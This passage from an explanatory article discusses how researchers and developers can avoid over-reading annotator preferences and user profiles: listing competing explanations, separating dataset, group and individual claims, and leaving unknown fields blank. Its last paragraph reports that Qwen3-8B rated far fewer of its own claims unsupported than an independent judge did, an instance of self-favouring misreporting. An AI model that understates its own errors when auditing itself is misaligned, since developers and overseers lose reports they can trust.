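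| For a question about formal outfits: outfit ideas or a history of the tuxedo | Outfit ideas | Either | Either |
| Two equally good outfits, one described as recycled fabric | Either | Either | The other outfit |

For refusals, researchers could show voters harmful requests written by other people. A voter who prefers chatbots to comply with her own harmful requests but refuse a stranger's probably doesn't think they should help everyone do harm.

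When such tests are too expensive, researchers can report every explanation that fits their evidence. There may be a great many, so a practical rule is to list those that predict held-out choices about equally well and would lead a developer to take different actions. "Annotators rejected responses about sustainability, perhaps because these were off topic, preachy or less practical" is less striking than "annotators reject sustainability", but it is much less likely to mislead readers.

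A report should also specify whether a claim is about a dataset, a group or a person, because each needs different evidence. The 34-point drop describes Community Alignment, with its particular prompts and responses. A claim about left-leaning annotators would need a separate estimate for them, and a claim about one annotator would need enough of her own choices. Neither the group estimate nor her choices would establish her reason without further evidence.

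Shang and colleagues' system gave every statement a score, even when it had no evidence. For example, when it found no evidence that someone snaps at people when annoyed, it recorded strong disagreement with that statement. Participants often agreed with such ratings, but 90 days of workplace messages may not show how a person behaves when angry, so "no evidence" would have been a more accurate entry than a score.

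Telling a model to assume nothing may not be enough. When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push models' internal activity towards "no information" about the user, the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Developers can instead leave unknown information blank in a stored record outside the model. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each item in a profile as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence or generated without evidence.

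Developers should not rely on a model's own audit to choose between models. Qwen3-8B classified only 13 percent of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share among the 12 models, but the separate judge classified 48.7 percent as unsupported, the highest share. For an annotator who rejected the thrift-shopping answer, the record could state which response she chose and that the rejected one stressed sustainability. The field for her reason could stay empty until she provides it or a further test identifies it.
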